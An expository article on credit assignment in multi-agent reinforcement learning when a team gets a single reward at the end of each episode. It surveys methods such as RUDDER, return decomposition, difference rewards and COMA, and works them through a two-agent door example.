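# Credit assignment from a single end-of-episode reward in multi-agent learning

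## The problem: one reward for a whole team's episode

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions earned a reward. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that one success may follow a vast number of internal decisions, and that the learner must divide the credit among them.

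Credit assignment is harder in a team. When several agents learn together and share one reward, each has to separate its own contribution to the result from everyone else's. If the reward arrives only once, after the last step, the feedback doesn't distinguish between moves or between agents.

### Agents, policies and returns

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, every agent receives the same reward. The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes in full. At each step the environment is in some state, which the agents do not see directly. Each agent gets an observation, which may cover only its own surroundings, and picks an action without knowing what the others are picking. Together, these actions form the joint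 action. The current state and the joint action determine the team's reward and, perhaps with some randomness, the next state.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing: it maps the agent's own history of observations and actions to a next action, or to a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and a trajectory, written τ, is the record of it. The return is the total reward of the episode. For an episode of T steps with reward r(t) at step t, the return counted from step t onward is

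G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t) r(T),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For tasks of limited length researchers often set γ to 1, and G(1) is then a plain sum.

The value V of a situation is the return the team can expect from there on if everyone keeps to the current policies. The action value Q is the same expectation after a particular action. The advantage, Q − V, is positive if the action does better than the policy's usual choice and negative if it does worse. Many algorithms use the advantage to measure credit, though Pignatelli and colleagues found that researchers share an idea of credit but quantify it in different ways.

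A learner can estimate these averages in two ways. In Monte Carlo learning, it waits for the episode to end and uses the return that followed. This return is right on average, but it varies a great deal because it includes the effects of every later action and random event. In temporal-difference learning, the learner updates after each step, moving its old estimate towards r + γ V(next), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. Building one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. It reduces the noise but brings in any error in the next estimate.

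In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training algorithm can use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' actions, but each agent's trained policy uses only its own observations. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, credit Kraemer and Banerjee with the first instance of this approach, in 2016. The alternative, a single controller that picks the whole joint action, scales poorly because N agents with 10 actions each have 10^N joint actions.

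### A reward that arrives only at the end

With an episodic reward, r(t) is zero at every step before the last, and the last step gives R(τ), a single number that may depend on the whole trajectory. In *STAS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define the team's aim as maximising the expected value of R(τ) over the trajectories that the policies produce. They separately assume that R(τ) is at least approximately a sum of per-step rewards. This assumption suits their examples, a count of defeated enemies or a team's score in a match, but the definition of an episodic reward doesn't guarantee it. For example, a judge may mark a finished performance as a whole, without adding up marks for its parts.

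If γ is 1, the return from any step is the same number, R(τ), as Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) point out in *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. This number is also the same for every agent.

Designers sometimes choose such a reward on purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained autonomous boats to share out maritime jobs. They gave no reward until the episode ended, to discourage greedy moves that consider only the current situation. The final reward combined the elapsed time with penalties for finished and unfinished tasks. They trained the boats with a Monte Carlo policy gradient, which raises or lowers the probability of each chosen action in proportion to R(τ) − b. Here R(τ) is the episode's return,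 and the baseline b is the average return over several runs of the same training episode. Every decision by every boat therefore becomes more likely after an above-average episode and less likely after a below-average one.

Every intermediate state in an episode has the same return, and Lin and colleagues describe these states as contributing equally to the outcome. Averaged over many episodes, however, the returns differ, because some situations lead to better endings than others. A learner can pick up these differences because good decisions appear more often in good episodes, but doing so takes many episodes. Bootstrapping is slow because, when every intermediate reward is zero, an early estimate can only copy the estimate after it. The final reward therefore affects the opening steps only once the estimates in between have changed. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly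 Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the choice as one between high bias in temporal-difference learning and high variance in Monte Carlo learning.

### The door example

An example with two agents and two steps shows the difficulty. At step 1, agent 1 either presses a switch or stays idle. Pressing the switch opens a door but subtracts 1 from the team's reward. At step 2, agent 2 either goes or waits, without seeing whether the door is open. Going adds 10 to the reward if the door is open and nothing if it is shut. Both agents see only the total reward, at the end of the episode.

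| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Hidden step rewards | Return shown | Return minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | go | −1, then 10 | 9 | 7 |
| press | wait | −1, then 0 | −1 | −3 |
| idle | go | 0, then 0 | 0 | −2 |
| idle | wait | 0, then 0 | 0 | −2 |

In the last column, both agents still choose at random with equal probability, so the average return is 2. Pressing has a value of 4, the mean of 9 and −1, which gives it an advantage of 2. Going has an advantage of 2.5. So on average, the learning signal favours the right action for each agent. But the single episode (press, wait) pushes agent 1 away from pressing with a strength of 3, even though agent 1 acted correctly and agent 2 did not. The episode (idle, go) likewise pushes agent 2 away from going.

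Even the average reward for an action depends on the partner. If agent 2 goes with probability p, pressing returns 10p − 1 on average and idling returns 0. Below p = 0.1, agent 1 learns to idle, which is its best choice given how agent 2 behaves. Once agent 1 never presses, going and waiting both return 0, so agent 2 has nothing to learn from. The team stays at 0, although it would get 9 if agent 1 pressed and agent 2 went.

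### Which step, and which agent

Temporal credit assignment means determining which steps contributed to the return, while agent credit assignment, called structural credit assignment in older papers, means determining which agents did. Maisonhaute and colleagues give an example of each. A chess player receives a result only when the game is over, though a win depends on more than the final move. In the multi-agent example, two collectors on a grid share a point for every resource either of them picks up. If agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B collects another, A learns to walk away because it shares the reward for B's pickup.

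Researchers have mostly studied credit over time and credit among agents separately. RUDDER, for instance, divides a return over time for a single learner, while COMA, QMIX and SQDDPG assign credit among agents. Chen and colleagues report that methods for crediting agents typically fail when the reward comes only at the end of the episode.

Agogino and Tumer (2004), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, argued that the two questions are the same. They took a single agent moving through a set of states and gave its decisions to a team. Each state has its own team member, called a node, which only picks the move out of that state. All the nodes pick at the start of the episode, and the original agent follows the choices it meets along its path. This turns one agent's sequence of decisions into simultaneous decisions by many nodes, so asking which step mattered is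 the same as asking which node did.

To credit a node, Agogino and Tumer used a difference reward, which is the team's total reward minus the total it would have had if that node had taken a default action. Their default action sends the agent into a dead end with no further reward. On a path with eight rewards, replacing the third node's move with the default leaves only the first two, so the node's credit is the sum of the other six, which is exactly the Monte Carlo return from that point. If the later moves are still unknown, the node can use an estimate of the rewards they will bring. With the usual choice of estimate, the formula becomes the update of Q-learning, a standard temporal-difference method. If the node leaves the unknown moves out, it gets credit only for its immediate reward, as if γ were 0. Leaving them out had seemed promising for teams because the resulting reward contains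 little noise from other agents. For one agent acting over time, it is plainly short-sighted, and Agogino and Tumer used the equivalence between the two settings to warn designers of teams against it.

However, the construction does not solve the episodic case. If every reward except the last is zero, a dead end anywhere on the path loses the whole return, so every node on the path still receives the same credit, R(τ). The construction is also more complicated for a team. With m agents on a grid of n squares, it needs n × m nodes, and when one agent drops out, the others keep earning rewards. Agogino and Tumer acknowledged that how much the team then loses depends on the particular system.

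### Late rewards and rare rewards

Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses delayed rewards with sparse ones. Actions may always affect a delayed reward, but the learner finds out late. When a reward is sparse, the learner's actions make no difference to the outcome except in a few instances.

Delay is clearest when the environment withholds the rewards for individual steps and gives only their sum at the end. In Cooperative Push, a task that Xiao and colleagues used, agents work together to move a large ball to a landmark. At every step the environment records the distances from agents to ball and from ball to landmark, and whether the agents are touching the ball, but it gives a weighted sum of these measurements as a reward only after the last step. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) compares immediate and withheld rewards in film recommendation. Its "dense"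 condition gives the learning algorithm a reward for each film recommended, while its "lump" condition gives only the sum. In both tasks, a mediocre episode still receives a different total from a slightly better one.

A rare reward offers no such gradation. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam et al., 2021) describes a large grid with a reward at a goal square, where a learner moving at random would probably see a return of zero everywhere it went. Or suppose that the door in the door example opened only if twenty agents pressed twenty switches, with no penalty for pressing. Agents pressing at random would open it about once in a million episodes. In all the others the return is 0, and no method of dividing it among the agents can distinguish pressing from idling. A reward can be late without being rare, as in chess, where the result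 comes only at the end but every game has one.

When rewards are rare, an agent must first explore to find behaviour worth learning from. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish this exploration problem from credit assignment using a task in which an agent must pick up a key and then use it to open a door with a reward behind it. Exploration is sufficient once the data contain some minimum number of successful runs. If the agent still fails to improve, the problem is credit assignment. The size of that minimum is an open question, and they propose using it to compare methods, with a lower minimum indicating better credit assignment. The two problems are harder to separate in a running system, because better credit assignment produces better policies, which collect more successes.

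Xiao and colleagues tried to compare the importance of credit assignment and exploration in a StarCraft battle of three units against five. Averaged over five runs, their method of redistributing the final reward won more often than MAVEN, a method for strategic exploration. However, the reward they withheld until the end of the episode was a graded sum, which carries far more detail than a win or a loss. Their result is good evidence that credit assignment matters when such a sum is withheld, but it provides little evidence about tasks where success is rare.

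### Counting the unknowns

Let c(i, t) be the credit due to agent i at step t. If the credits must account for the whole return R(τ), each episode gives only one equation, which is that the credits sum to R(τ). Xiao and colleagues ran Cooperative Push with 15 agents for 25 steps, so there were 375 credits to determine from one observed return. Their predator-and-prey task with 15 agents lasted 50 steps, which makes 750 credits. Their largest StarCraft team had nine units and played for up to 180 steps, which makes up to 1,620 credits.

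More episodes help only if the same unknowns appear in several of them. Suppose each action in the door example had a fixed credit wherever it occurred. The four returns would then give four equations in four unknowns, but these equations have no solution. Going returns 10 more than waiting after a press, but the same as waiting after idling, so the credit for going would have to be both 10 more than the credit for waiting and equal to it.

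Centralised training can avoid this problem, because the algorithm may know whether the door was open even though agent 2 did not. If going through an open door and going at a shut one count as different acts, more than one set of credits satisfies all four equations. For example, a credit of −1 for pressing and 10 for going through the open door adds up to 9. A credit of 9 for pressing and 0 for going also works, if waiting at an open door has a credit of −10. Both divisions reproduce every return in the table, so no number of further episodes can distinguish them.

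## Dividing a return over time

Infinitely many sets of credits reproduce every return in the door example, so a method that divides a return over time needs a rule for choosing one. Most methods are designed to find a division that speeds up learning. Such a division has to fix the problems that a delayed reward causes in temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning.

### What a delay costs

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) analysed how slowly temporal-difference learning passes a delayed reward back to earlier steps. Suppose that every estimate starts at zero, that the only reward, r, follows the last step, and that each update moves an estimate a fraction α of the way to its target. After the first episode, the estimate for the last step is αr. The estimate for the step before it first changes in the second episode, when it becomes α²r. In general, the estimate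 i steps before the last first changes i episodes later, by α^(i+1) r. With α = 0.1 and i = 10, this change is a hundred-billionth of the reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed to remove the bias grows exponentially with the delay, but their theorem covers only the first update, and later updates are larger. If every episode follows the same path to the same reward, the estimate after n episodes equals r times the probability of at least i + 1 heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The estimate reaches about half of r after (i + 1)/α episodes (110 in this example), so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the delay. The exponential claim concerns learners whose paths vary with chance and exploration, and the support for it in that case comes from experiments in small artificial tasks.

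Some temporal-difference methods use eligibility traces, which pass part of each error straight back to earlier steps. That part is multiplied by γλ for each step back, where λ is a setting below 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, a step 50 steps before the reward receives half a per cent of the error.

Monte Carlo learning has no such bias, but it has to average out noise. If γ is 1, the variance of the return after action a in state s is

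Var(s, a) = ω(s, a) + E[Var(s′, a′)],

where ω is the variance that arises at this step and the last term is the average variance of whatever follows. A noisy step late in the episode therefore adds variance to every earlier situation that can lead to it. If each situation has three possible predecessors, one noisy situation affects three others a step earlier and up to nine a step before that. Arjona-Medina and colleagues showed that, with random connections between situations, the number affected grows exponentially for short delays. Once the noise reaches nearly every situation, the growth is only linear. The noise in any single estimate need not get worse as the delay grows, but more estimates have it.

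### RUDDER: paying for changes in the prediction

RUDDER moves the reward to the steps where the expected return changes. It first trains a network on finished episodes to predict their returns. The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. After every step, it predicts the final return from the episode so far. The redistributed reward for a step is the prediction after that step minus the prediction before it.

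The differences between consecutive predictions add up to the last prediction minus the first, because the intermediate predictions cancel. If the last prediction misses the true return, RUDDER adds the error as an extra reward at the end, so that the total stays correct. An ordinary algorithm, such as Q-learning or a policy gradient, then learns from the new rewards while the network keeps training on new episodes.

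In the door example, suppose that both agents choose each action with equal probability and that the network predicts perfectly. Before either agent acts, it predicts 2, the average return. It predicts 4 after a press, and 9 if agent 2 then goes.

| Episode | Successive predictions | Reward for step 1 | Reward for step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| press, go | 2, 4, 9 | 2 | 5 |
| press, wait | 2, 4, −1 | 2 | −5 |
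| idle, go | 2, 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| idle, wait | 2, 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |

No action affects the 2 at the start, and adding it to the two rewards in each row gives the return. Agent 1 now receives 2 for every press, whatever agent 2 does. Under the undivided return, agent 1's signal for pressing was 7 in one episode and −3 in the other.

After a press, the possible rewards for step 2 are 5 and −5, which average zero. This is the property that RUDDER aims for: at every point in the episode, the expected sum of future rewards should be zero. An action's value is then just the average of its immediate reward, so the learner doesn't have to pass estimates back through a chain of steps or average over everything that happens later. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that a redistribution has this property exactly when the expected reward for each step is

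q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

where q is the action value in the original delayed task under the current policy. They also proved that redistributing the return in this way keeps the same optimal policies, a result that a later section takes up.

Because q depends on the policy, the credits change as the agents learn. If agent 2 always goes, the prediction after a press is 9, and going gets no credit. If agent 2 goes only 5% of the time, the prediction after a press is −0.5. With agent 1 still choosing at random, pressing then gets a credit of −0.25 and idling gets 0.25. RUDDER would train agent 1 to idle, just as the undivided return would but with less noise, so it doesn't get the team out of a bad pattern of play.

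The door example also makes RUDDER look more capable than it is, because only one agent acts at each step, so dividing the return over time also divides it between the agents. If both agents acted in the same step, they would share a single redistributed reward. The later methods AREL and STAS divide returns over agents and time jointly.

In practice the predictions are imperfect, and their errors carry over into the rewards. If the prediction drifts from 4 to 4.3 for no reason, the step earns a reward of 0.3. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM partly because its successive predictions draw on the same memory, so their errors tend to cancel in the difference. A late state may also contain all the information that determines the reward. A network could then predict the return from that state alone and give no credit to the earlier action that caused the return. RUDDER counters this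 by feeding the network the changes between successive steps.

One of RUDDER's test tasks isolates the variance problem. The learner makes a single choice at the start, then drifts at random between "charged" and "neutral" states. Visits to charged states raise or lower the final reward, but these effects cancel on average, leaving a small bonus for the right first choice. A Monte Carlo learner has to detect this bonus despite the noise of the whole episode, whereas RUDDER's network can attribute the noise to the steps where it arose. Over 100 trials at each delay, RUDDER solved the task significantly faster than Monte Carlo learning or Q-learning with eligibility traces.

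The results on 52 Atari video games are much less clear. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with and without RUDDER, using three random seeds per game. RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and slower in 20. Its final score was higher in 29 and lower in 23, a split that chance could easily produce. The improvement was considerable in four games they selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where the score arrives well after the throw. They warn that RUDDER may not help where rewards come promptly, because training the LSTM takes extra time, and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

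### Fitting a reward for each step

A more direct method looks for a reward r̂(s, a) for each combination of situation and action, such that the rewards along an episode add up to its return. It chooses r̂ to minimise the squared error

L = E[ (R(τ) − Σ_t r̂(s_t, a_t))² ],

averaged over the recorded episodes. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analysed this method for tasks with finitely many situations and actions. If D is a table with one row per episode, counting how often each combination occurred, and R is the list of returns, the solution is

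r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀR.

The small constant λ penalises large rewards and makes the solution unique.

In the door example, fixed credits for the actions can't reproduce the returns, and least squares measures the error. The closest fit using only the actions starts from the average return of 2, then adds or subtracts 2 for agent 1's action and 2.5 for agent 2's.

| Episode | Return | Best fit from actions alone | Error |
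|---|---|---|---|
| press, go | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| press, wait | −1 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| idle, go | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| idle, wait | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

It misses every return by 2.5.

A model whose input also includes whether the door is open fits exactly for any reward c for pressing, as long as going through the open door earns 9 − c and waiting at it earns −1 − c. Among these exact fits, the formula of Efroni and colleagues with a very small λ gives the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards, which has c = 8/3. Requiring zero expected future reward under random play gives c = 4, so going earns 5 and waiting earns −5. This is RUDDER's division, with the fixed 2 counted as part of step 1. The original step rewards had c = −1.

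### Spreading the return evenly

The simplest division gives every step an equal share of the return. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) turns this into a method called iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR). Each combination of situation and action gets a "guidance reward" equal to the average return of all past episodes that contained it. IRCR rescales the returns to the range 0 to 1 and updates the averages as new episodes arrive. It requires no extra network, and in large tasks it labels each recorded step with the return of its own episode.

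Gangwani and colleagues tested the method on a 50 × 50 grid where the only reward was the negative of the learner's distance from a goal after 150 steps. During 15,000 episodes, sensible guidance rewards emerged along the diagonal from start to goal, and Q-learning did better with them than with the original reward. The guidance rewards stayed inaccurate in the far corners, which the learner did not need to visit.

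In the door example under random play, before any rescaling, pressing gets 4 and idling gets 0. Going through the open door gets 9, waiting at it gets −1, and either action at a shut door gets 0. These rewards don't add up to the true returns. Pressing and then waiting collects 3, more than the 0 for idling, although its true return is −1. The average return after a press already includes what agent 2 sometimes earns by going through the door, so the method counts part of the return twice. The averages improve as the policy improves, but Gangwani and colleagues argue for convergence only qualitatively, by analogy with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly selects the fittest policies from a population.

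Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, connected the even split to least squares. Their starting point was a practical problem: computing the squared error for one episode means running the reward model on every step, which is expensive when episodes are long. They therefore pick K of the episode's T steps at random, add up the model's rewards for those steps, and multiply by T/K to estimate the total. The loss is

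L_K = E[ (R(τ) − (T/K) Σ_{t in sample} r̂(s_t, a_t))² ].

The estimated total is right on average, but squaring the error adds its variance to the loss. Ren and colleagues worked out the result:

L_K = L + E[ T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)) ],

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the model's rewards within an episode. The extra term is a penalty for unequal rewards, and the subsequence length K sets its strength. For an episode of 100 steps, the factor that depends on K is 1 for K = 1, about 0.09 for K = 10 and 0.01 for K = 50. At K = 100 it vanishes, which leaves ordinary least squares. At K = 1, with episodes of equal length and a sufficiently flexible model, the best reward for each combination is the average of R(τ)/T over the episodes that contain it. That is IRCR's guidance reward divided by T.

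Ren and colleagues regard the penalty as useful in itself, because a dataset has far fewer returns than steps and least squares alone leaves the rewards undetermined. They report large improvements over earlier methods on simulated robots with episodic rewards, and found the penalty crucial to these improvements. The penalty favors even rewards, which suit a running robot because its distance builds up a little at every step. It suits a task less well when one action in a hundred earns the whole return, since the correct rewards are then very unequal. Choosing K is therefore partly a guess about how evenly the task's rewards are spread.

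*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* introduces Diaster, a method that gives credit to longer pieces of an episode. Diaster cuts an episode in two at some step and trains a model so that the credits for the two pieces add up to the return, wherever the cut falls. The reward for a step is the credit for the episode through that step minus the credit through the previous step, averaged over the episodes in which the same situation and action occur.

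Diaster's model takes a whole piece of an episode as input, so it can represent combinations of actions within that piece. But fitting the return exactly at every cut again requires the return to be a sum over steps. Suppose an episode has three steps that can occur in any combination. Moving the cut from before step 2 to after it adds some amount to the first piece's credit and takes the same amount from the second's. The change in the first piece's credit can't depend on step 3, and the change in the second's can't depend on step 1, so the amount depends only on step 2. The return is therefore a sum of three separate credits, one for each step. When the return isn't such a sum, Diaster has to trade off errors between the cuts.

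### Asking a language model what mattered

All these methods learn the division from the returns. *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, from October 2026, instead uses a language model's prior knowledge. Its "explanatory world model", Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives a finished episode and lists the earlier events that plausibly contributed to each outcome, with a weight for each event. A fixed procedure then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights. This can be repeated, passing part of an event's reward back to that event's own causes, without changing the total reward.

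In one episode of Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, the final reward of 4 consisted of 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. The first round moved the reward back to these three achievements. The second moved part of it to the actions that made them possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe.

The comparison methods were PPO and LaRe, in which a language model defines features of an episode and a trained model turns them into rewards. In Crafter episodes of up to 150 steps, the explanatory model and LaRe had similar returns. At 1,000 steps, the explanatory model's return was about twice LaRe's, while PPO stayed close to random play. Results were similar in WordCraft, a game about combining items into new ones. All the methods solved the version that needed two combinations, but only the explanatory model solved the one that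 needed three.

These results are strong for tasks that resemble those described in a language model's training text. A model that has learned from text that pickaxes cut stone doesn't have to learn it from returns, and this advantage would shrink in a task with unfamiliar rules. The recommendation experiments in the same work provide less evidence about dividing a return. On logged data from a video service, the best explanatory variant improved one measure of prediction by two percentage points, but LaRe produced larger changes in the ranking measures. In a simulated version of the service, the large gains came from a rule that blocked recommendations likely to make users leave, without redistributing reward.

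The procedure also has nothing to redistribute when the return is zero. If the language model gave equal weight to pressing and going in the door example, each would earn 4.5 after a success. In an episode where agent 1 idled, both agents would receive zero, whereas RUDDER gives agent 1 −2 for idling.

### When the return is not a sum

Least squares assumes additivity over time, meaning that some function of the current situation and action gives rewards that sum, at least approximately, to the return of every episode. Ren and colleagues note that without any such structure, a learner might have to try every possible trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the episode's length.

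A win-or-lose outcome is a good test of the additivity assumption. Suppose that pressing the switch carries no penalty, and that the team gets 1 if agent 1 presses and agent 2 goes, and 0 otherwise. A model given only the actions is off by 0.25 on every return. A model that is also given the door's state can fit every return exactly by assigning 1 to going through the open door and 0 to everything else, but this leaves the entire reward on the last step, where it started. The same is possible in any game whose final position shows the result. Additivity then holds trivially, so an exact fit doesn't show that the model has identified which earlier moves mattered.

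RUDDER doesn't need additivity in this sense, because the differences between successive predictions always sum to the total change in the prediction. In the win-or-lose version, the predictions under random play are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so pressing gets a credit of 0.25 and going gets 0.5. But suppose one agent sets the switches on the twenty-switch door in 20 successive steps, with no sign of a mistake until the end. The predicted chance of success under random play doubles with each correct choice, so the last choice gets a credit of 0.5 and the first gets about a millionth. The network can't learn even these values until it has been trained on an episode in which the door opens.

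Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that no method can get around this. They studied offline learning, in which the learner gets a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't collect more. For outcomes that are 1 only if every one of H steps succeeds, they constructed a family of tasks in which any learner with n episodes falls short of the best policy by at least

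¼ (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

on average in the worst case. Getting the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) episodes, which is 262,144 for 20 steps and about 280 trillion for 50. The tasks contain no randomness in their transitions, and the recorded episodes cover every relevant action well. The trouble is that almost all the episodes have the same outcome.

Most contests are easier than this because many different sequences of moves win. Ren and Xie measure the difficulty partly with a coefficient κ, which compares how much two candidate reward functions differ step by step with how much their predicted outcomes differ. A large κ means very different reward functions produce almost the same outcomes. If κ and a similar coefficient for the planning stage are moderate, and the rule for combining steps is known and suitably structured, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with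 the length of the episode.

### How much information a total loses

Efroni and colleagues showed that learning remains feasible when the return is a sum of rewards and the learner sees only the total. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all combinations of situation and action, of the expected number of visits times the reward. Each episode's return is therefore a noisy measurement of a linear function whose unknown coefficients are the rewards. This is close to the linear bandit, a well-understood problem in which a learner repeatedly picks a vector and sees a noisy linear function of it.

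For S situations, A actions and n episodes of H steps, their practical algorithm has a total shortfall against the best policy of order

S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √n,

leaving out logarithms. The average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√n, so the learner approaches the best policy from totals alone. Monte Carlo policy gradients can also use the total directly, without any division. Efroni and colleagues caution, however, that the number of episodes they need can grow exponentially with H when exploration is hard.

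Three more recent works compare learning from totals with learning from per-step rewards. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies offline learning. Its procedure fits per-step rewards to half of the recorded episodes by least squares, uses them to fill in rewards for the other half, and then runs any standard offline algorithm on that half. The error depends on coverage, the largest ratio of how often the policy of interest takes an action in a situation to how often the recorded data contain that action in that situation. Jia and colleagues proved that the data need to cover only individual situations and actions. Requiring the data to cover whole trajectories would make the ratio exponentially large. With coverage of individual situations and actions, learning from totals is no harder than learning from per-step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the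 length of the episode.

Ren and Xie found that, when coverage is good, a learner that sees only episode totals needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes of H steps to come within ε of the best policy, compared with H³/ε² for a learner that sees per-step rewards. For 50-step episodes, learning from totals therefore takes about 50 times as many recorded episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ren and Xie prove that this increase is unavoidable with a fixed chain that has one state per step and two actions. The learner has nothing to explore and no transitions to learn in this task, so the increase comes entirely from summing H rewards into one number.

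Totals compare less well with per-step rewards when the learner has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that comes within a factor of about H of a standard per-step method, provided that some fixed distribution of data could cover all the policies under consideration. But it also gives a two-step task with known transitions where totals are exponentially worse. The rewards in this task follow a simple formula with d unknown parameters. A learner that sees both rewards can exploit the formula and needs about d²/ε² episodes, while one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in d, because adding the rewards hides the formula. Since the return here is a plain sum, additivity alone doesn't make totals sufficient for efficient learning.

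They also found a problem with fitting a reward model first and then exploring as if it were correct. A wrong model can lead the learner into regions where new episodes never reveal the error, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the value estimates together. RUDDER and randomized return decomposition both fit a reward model and pass its output to a separate learner. This result means that refitting the model on new data doesn't guarantee success, though it doesn't show that these methods fail on ordinary tasks.

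All these theorems concern a single learner. The same mathematics applies to a team with one central controller if an "action" means a joint action, but the coverage ratio can then become very large. With five agents and ten actions each, random play produces any particular joint action once in 100,000 attempts, so the coverage ratio for a policy that always chooses it is 100,000. The number of episodes in Ren and Xie's guarantee is proportional to this ratio. Seeing the reward for every step would reduce that number by a factor of H but would not change the coverage ratio.

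## Dividing a reward among agents

Even after a return is divided among time steps, agents that act in the same step share one reward, and each has to determine how much of it depended on its own action. There are several ways to define an agent's contribution, and they give different answers even for the door example.

The comparison is simplest if both agents in the example act at the same time. The returns are still 9 for (press, go), −1 for (press, wait) and 0 whenever agent 1 idles. Agent 2 could not see the door anyway, so it faces the same choice as before.

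### Difference rewards

Agent i's difference reward, the team's reward minus what it would have been had that agent taken a default action, is

D_i = G(a) − G(a_−i, c_i),

where G is the team's reward, a is the joint action, a_−i is the actions of everyone except agent i, and c_i is agent i's default action. Some versions remove the agent from the system instead of giving it a default.

With idling and waiting as the defaults, the team would have received 0 if agent 1 had idled while agent 2 went, so agent 1's difference reward for the outcome of 9 is 9. If agent 2 had waited, the team would have received −1, so agent 2's difference reward is 10. These sum to 19 rather than 9 because the 10 behind the door required both agents and each gets credit for all of it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a milder case, in which three agents have difference rewards of 6, 6 and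 3, which sum to 15, one more than the team's total of 14.

The agents' credits can also sum to less than the team reward. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) uses a task in which agents spread out over a grid to observe points of interest, and only the best observation of each point counts. If two agents observe a point equally well, removing either one leaves the reward unchanged, so neither gets credit for that point.

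These mismatches need not mislead the agents. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) points out that any action that raises D_i also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did. Changing the default moves all of an agent's credits up or down together. If agent 1's default were pressing, it would get 0 for pressing and −9 for idling while agent 2 goes, and the gap would still be 9.

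Difference rewards reduce the noise from other agents. In another of Devlin and colleagues' tasks, 100 agents choose among five sections of a beach, and a section with x agents adds x·e^(−x/7) to the team's reward, which is highest at seven agents. An agent's difference reward depends only on its own section, because the other four cancel out. On a section with four agents, each gets about 0.30. On a section with 20, each gets about −0.11, because the team would do better if one of them left. Over 30 runs, agents learning from difference rewards did significantly better than those learning from the team's total.

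It is often hard to find out what the team would have received. In the beach example, the reward formula is known, but most tasks require a simulator and a separate simulation for each agent. A learned model of the reward can replace the simulator, but the designer still has to choose a default action, and Foerster and colleagues note that the right choice is often unclear. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) addresses this problem for continuous actions.

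### COMA: comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour

Foerster and colleagues' method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), needs neither a simulator nor a default action. During training, a network called a critic learns the value Q(s, a) of each joint action a in state s. COMA then compares the joint action with what the critic predicts if agent i had followed its usual habits while everyone else did the same as before:

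A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | h_i) Q(s, (a_−i, b)).

The sum runs over all of agent i's possible actions b, and π_i(b | h_i) is the probability that agent i chooses b given its own history h_i.

Suppose agent 2 goes and agent 1 presses half the time. Pressing leads to a reward of 9 and idling to 0, so the average is 4.5, and agent 1's advantage for pressing is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. If agent 2 also goes half the time, its average reward after a press is the mean of 9 and −1, which is 4, so its advantage for going is 9 − 4 = 5. The table gives the credits for all four outcomes when both agents choose at random, with agent 1's credit first in each pair.

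| Outcome | Return minus average (same for both) | Difference rewards | COMA advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| press, go | 7 | 9 and 10 | 4.5 and 5 |
| press, wait | −3 | −1 and 0 | −0.5 and −5 |
| idle, go | −2 | 0 and 0 | −4.5 and 0 |
| idle, wait | −2 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |

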